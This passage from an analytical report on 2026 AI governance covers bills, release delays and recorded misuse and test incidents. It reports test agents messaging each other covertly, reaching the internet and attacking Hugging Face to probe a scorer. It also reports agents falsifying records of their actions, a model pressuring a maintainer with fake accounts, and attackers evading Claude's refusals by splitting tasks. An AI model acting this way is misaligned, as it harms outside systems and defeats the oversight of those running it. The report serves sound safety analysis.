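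Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is probably the most serious, because the agents that attacked outside systems in 2026 got much of their skill from training after pretraining. A limit that moved effort there could make models less predictable without making them much weaker. A perplexity limit seems useful alongside other measures, but relying on it alone seems risky.

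### Three bills with the power to block a release

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier models. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
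| Sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power to block | The Commerce Secretary can stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without a licence | The government can block a dangerous model |
| Notable feature | Lets the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow | Approval comes before every advanced release | No binding federal safety standards |

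Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a model stays unreleased until the regulator approves it, so a slow or overworked regulator delays harmless models. If the regulator instead has to intervene to stop a release, as SAFE's blocking power suggests, a slow regulator lets dangerous models through. SAFE reduces that risk by testing models before companies use them internally as well as before release. It would also let the regulator limit the growth of capabilities or the inputs to development, but it doesn't specify whether to measure computing power, test results or perplexity.

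SAFE is the only one of the three with support from both parties, but it is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months would bring as much progress as nearly three years did previously, so the emergency power might matter more than the rest of the bill.

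Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. In October, Hashim criticised a leaked draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). He called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Six weeks later, Amodei called for government power to block releases and training. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026), he also wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed, and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. These positions differ considerably from the draft Hashim described, and the company's lobbying in 2027 will show which approach it prefers.

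### How much time the delays gained

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the same delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead over another even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

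The project uses a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. It runs the model under many different assumptions and reports the middle result. Lifland explains that Anthropic delayed one pretraining run but did not stop its research. Staff can keep improving their methods and existing models, and use those improvements in January.

A rough calculation shows how a six-week delay can set research back by much less than six weeks. Suppose the delayed model would have made Anthropic's research 5% faster than its existing models do (an invented figure), and that everything after this run returns to the original schedule. By going without the model for 42 days, Anthropic would lose 42 × 0.05, or about two days of research. If the model would have made research 50% faster, the loss would be three weeks. Lifland thinks the published estimate is slightly too low.

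Amodei is probably right that a delay hurts Anthropic. If the company leads a rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up half that lead. But Lifland is probably also right that the world gets dangerous capabilities at nearly the same time despite the delay.

Another of Anthropic's promises may slow things down more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. The same computer model gives these median delays if companies keep up such waits as AI research speeds up:

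| Wait before using a new model for research | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves, so their results don't independently support Lifland's. The total delay can exceed one waiting period because the wait applies to each new model. It stays fairly small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is far short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped pacing might gain.

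All these figures rest on one model of a process that nobody has observed, so there is little reason to trust the exact numbers of days. The ranking is more believable, since repeating a wait for every AI model should slow research more than delaying one training run.

### Whether safeguards improved

The companies that delayed releases, including Anthropic, said they needed time to improve their safeguards. Whether they used the time for this matters more than the postponement of capabilities, which was not the main purpose of the delays.

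The evidence is best for Astra. It refused 91.5% of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which matches what OpenAI said it was working on in August. But this comparison doesn't show how Astra scored before the pause, so some of the improvement may have come from training that OpenAI had already planned.

The same figures cast doubt on the June restriction. OpenAI had paired Sol with "stronger safeguards", yet the model itself failed to refuse 41% of these requests. Other safeguards, such as account checks and monitoring, may have stopped many of them. Even so, a few weeks of limited access seem to have done more to give the approved customers a head start than to make the released model hard to misuse. The government changed the list of Mythos 5's users, but nothing suggests that the model itself became safer during its two weeks offline.

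It is too early to judge Anthropic's November delays. Amodei has said he could extend the training delay if he is unsatisfied with progress by January, which is a better rule than a fixed date. It would be better still if Anthropic published its November test scores for classifiers and security, and let the embedded evaluators repeat the tests before training starts. Otherwise the company will judge its own progress, and it now has many new shareholders to satisfy. It raised $81 billion in a share sale before its stock market debut on 19 November, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

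### Cryptographic weaknesses found with unreleased models

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They had informed the US government before the disclosure. The day before the joint statement, Hashim and colleagues noted that the National Security Agency was already urging immediate action to upgrade cryptography.

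The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The claim about ability therefore has better outside support than Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview had on the day it announced them. The Financial Times reported that the work does not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

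Here the companies are holding back a discovery as well as the models that made it. A software company can fix a flaw in its own program with an update, but a cryptographic algorithm with a weakness has to be replaced in every product that uses it. Publishing the attack method before that happens would help attackers much more than defenders, who can start switching to the new standards without knowing how the attack works.

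But secrecy protects the old algorithms only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies have already found them separately, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too. Open-weight models usually trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. If that holds here, anyone will be able to start searching for the method at some point between March and December 2027. It may take longer, because that lag is measured from released models, and the models that found the weaknesses were internal. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own cryptography by mid-2027, but many hospitals, banks and small governments will probably need longer. Replacement also can't protect messages that attackers have already copied, if the weaknesses turn out to make them readable.

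## Harm and misbehaviour recorded from AI systems in use and under test

Companies and officials justified most of the 2026 restrictions with predictions of future harm. Criminals and spies were already misusing weaker models that anyone could buy, and several of the strongest models attacked real companies while their developers were testing them. The misuse and the attacks both help to test those predictions, though the records are incomplete.

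### Where the records come from

Most public information about misuse comes from the companies that sell the models. They can examine activity on their own servers, which outsiders cannot, but they can report only the misuse they detect. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, and nobody knows how many it missed. Attackers who use stolen access keys are especially hard to spot because their requests appear to come from the customer who owns the key.

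Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents its cases as the most notable and novel the company has found, so they are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. WDBO points out that the report came out two days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety, while the company was preparing to go public. A company in that position has reasons both to look vigilant and to avoid looking dangerous, though the timing proves nothing.

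The other sources have different weaknesses. Governments have intelligence that companies lack, but they often publish their judgements without the evidence. Incident databases rely heavily on press reports, so they favour events that journalists found interesting. Security firms count attacks on many victims, usually without knowing whether the attacker used AI. Even when an attacker did use a model, the same person might have managed the break-in without it, perhaps a week later, and a real attack has no control group, as an uplift trial does, to test this.

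### The spying campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations, and concluded that the Chinese state was behind it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It banned the accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

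The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its results, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

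Outsiders doubted parts of this account. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) is listed in the public AI Incident Database's entry on the campaign, and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a similar disagreement. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who supports open models, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open models regulated out of existence.

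Even if correct, the 80 to 90% figure measures how much labour the group saved, not how much more it stole. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work and their time was the only limit, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. But the group may have had plenty of staff and too few ways into its targets. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets it would have broken into with ordinary tools. The campaign is better evidence about use, the third claim in a prediction of danger, because capable attackers chose a commercial model and got past its safeguards. Anthropic saw this happen months before it restricted Claude Mythos Preview.

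### Misuse from December 2025 to August 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting similar methods among criminals, students and a lone activist. The table gives its main hacking cases.

| Who used Claude | What they did | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stolen government and drone-industry email; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
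| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Stole data and demanded payment | Over a terabyte from one technology provider; access to an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and searched for unknown vulnerabilities | Student data from an education company; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
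| A French-speaking activist | Attacked European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records, some including political opinions |

In every case the model was a version of Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos-class models, and cites their safeguards as a reason. This is encouraging, but by the end of August Fable 5 had been out for less than three months, including about two weeks offline. Attackers may also have stayed with Opus because it was good enough, or used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

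One Russian-speaking criminal, explicitly looking for a better model, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed every time. The case supports both sides of the argument about restricted access, because criminals do want the models that companies withhold, and at least this one had not managed to get access.

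Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its cases only partly support this, since one of the Chinese undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, instead predicts that mid-level groups will benefit most, because they can recognise a model's mistakes but used to lack staff. It describes a single capable operator who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. Claude refused to help, but the operator got around the refusal within 40 minutes and then personally directed every stage of the attack.

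CSIS and Anthropic agree that AI's main effect so far is to make familiar kinds of attack faster and cheaper. Anthropic says this is a bigger risk than AI writing exploits in large numbers, although it restricted a model mainly because it wrote exploits so well. The statement and the restriction are compatible if attackers haven't yet had a model with that skill. Still, most of the misuse on record is not the kind the restriction was meant to prevent.

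Anthropic also published five biology cases, the first from any private company as far as it knows. None involved an attack, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. In one case, its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The request came through a service that gave researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later sent sensitive requests to other companies' more permissive models. In another case, the filters limited a bird flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. The filters reduced the help these researchers got from Anthropic's best models, but a determined user could switch to a company with weaker filters.

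### Attack numbers before and after April 2026

If the new hacking models had quickly made the internet more dangerous, attacks should have risen noticeably after April 2026. The best regular count comes from VulnCheck, which records each vulnerability when evidence first appears that somebody has exploited it. Garrity counted 884 such vulnerabilities in 2025 (*State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). VulnCheck counted 495 in the first half of 2026 (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026), 10% more than in the previous six months (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

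These figures imply about 434 in the first half of 2025 and 450 in the second, so the count grew by about 14% in a year. It had grown by 15% in 2025, so growth shows no sign of accelerating.

Only twelve weeks of that half-year came after Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. At the earlier rate of 75 a month, a doubling from that day would have brought the total to about 660. The data therefore count against a sudden doubling, unless much of the evidence has yet to surface. They are consistent with a modest effect, since a 20% rise from the same day would have given a total of about 492, almost exactly what VulnCheck found.

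VulnCheck also reports that the share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploited fell from 1.9% to 1.4% in a year. Attackers exploited more vulnerabilities than before, but the share fell because the number published rose by roughly half. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. This figure covers only published vulnerabilities, so it is little evidence about any that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

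Attackers were already getting faster before April. In 2025, they exploited 28.96% of the vulnerabilities in Garrity's count on or before the day of official publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*) that some of these had appeared in public advisories earlier, so not all were secret when the attacks began. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found a steeper rise in confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws, from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. Because these trends were already under way, faster attacks in late 2026 would not by themselves show that the new models were responsible.

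CSIS cites a widely reported figure from the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. This count goes up when existing attackers start using AI, even if they attack no more often. Losses are even harder to attribute to AI. CSIS says North Korean operations that use AI to get remote jobs under false identities made about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but it doesn't estimate how much they would have made without AI. None of these sources compares total losses before and after April.

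Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a similar null result in its annual review. Its head, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in vulnerabilities that companies were finding. The intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had said in June that the timeline was months, not years. Five months later, this prediction had not yet been proved wrong, but the attack figures gave it little support.

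The British incident counts don't show a trend either, because they cover different categories of incident. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 204 of the 429 incidents in the NCSC's 2025 review were "nationally significant". RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports more than 200 incidents that affected critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026.

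The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, that means a probability of about 80 to 90%. The headline of ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) presents the forecast as a certainty. This forecast, at least, can be checked, but even if it comes true, someone will still have to judge whether AI made the attack any worse.

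### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 exploit-writing tasks, to measure the hacking ability of several models. Each agent (a copy of a model working on one task) had its own virtual computer, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact the other agents. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

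Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They used an internal service meant for installing software to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% took part in the exchange. Some agents that found the messages declined to join in and described the activity as unethical in their reasoning.

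Within hours, the agents found a general way to produce the answers to their tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

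The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login details and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. At OpenAI, they gained administrator control of a research cluster, though the company reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received its own first alert on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how much this mattered. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

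METR's investigation is the best independent evidence about the incident, but it was narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did much of the analysis with AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation focused almost entirely on 7 to 13 July. It did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in, so the claim about the missed alert relies on OpenAI's own account.

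OpenAI used the main model only internally and never intended to release it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which became generally available that month. Greenblatt also reports that over 7% of the transcripts contained small trials in which agents falsified the record of what they had done. The falsification seemed mostly aimed at fooling the scorer and rarely at deceiving people. But the same methods could mislead a human investigator, so developers need logs that their agents cannot alter.

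Another investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The claim that it was a major warning shot is easier to defend than the claim that it might be the last, since other incidents came to light within weeks. However, a more capable model might well hide its actions better.

### Other incidents during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic also faulted the models, judging their behaviour misaligned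 because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

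In July, during an AISI hacking test with internet access, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

AISI's later experiments give reason to doubt that clearer instructions could prevent such attacks. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

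There are probably more incidents than these. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such cases systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

### Harm after release and harm before it

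Most limits on release were meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model. Spies, extortionists and activists all used Claude in real attacks, which is strong evidence that outsiders will try. The evidence that a stronger model would bring a sudden wave of harm is much weaker. But companies had kept the strongest hacking abilities behind filters or vetting, so supporters of release limits would not expect to have seen such a wave either.

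No limit on release could have prevented the main attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind it. Such limits don't cover models that stay inside the company, but they are no less useful against criminals. They may also conflict with safety inside the company. If a rule requires months of hacking tests before release, developers have to run powerful models with weakened safeguards for that long, which is how all these incidents began.

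The incidents strengthen the case for limiting development, though it is less clear what kind of limit would help. OpenAI found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. Extending those protections to internal work therefore seems easier than slowing down, but a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a developer runs so many agents. If it had applied equally to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and one agent's discovery was enough to let hundreds of others in. Hacking tests also run with some safeguards off, so testers depend on the test environment to contain the model, and better models will find more ways out. The incidents therefore support requiring secure isolation and monitoring before a developer runs a more capable model, and a delay if those aren't ready.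 They are weaker evidence for a pause of any fixed length.

Test incidents may stand out only because developers can document them so well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year the public learns of 80% of 10 serious test incidents and 0.5% of 1,000 serious cases of misuse. The record would show eight test incidents and five cases of misuse, even though misuse was 100 times as common. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the actions and written reasoning of OpenAI's agents, but nobody has comparable records for a criminal running an open-weight model at home.

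However, 80% may be far too high for test incidents. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May, and the public learned of it only after the agents had attacked another company.
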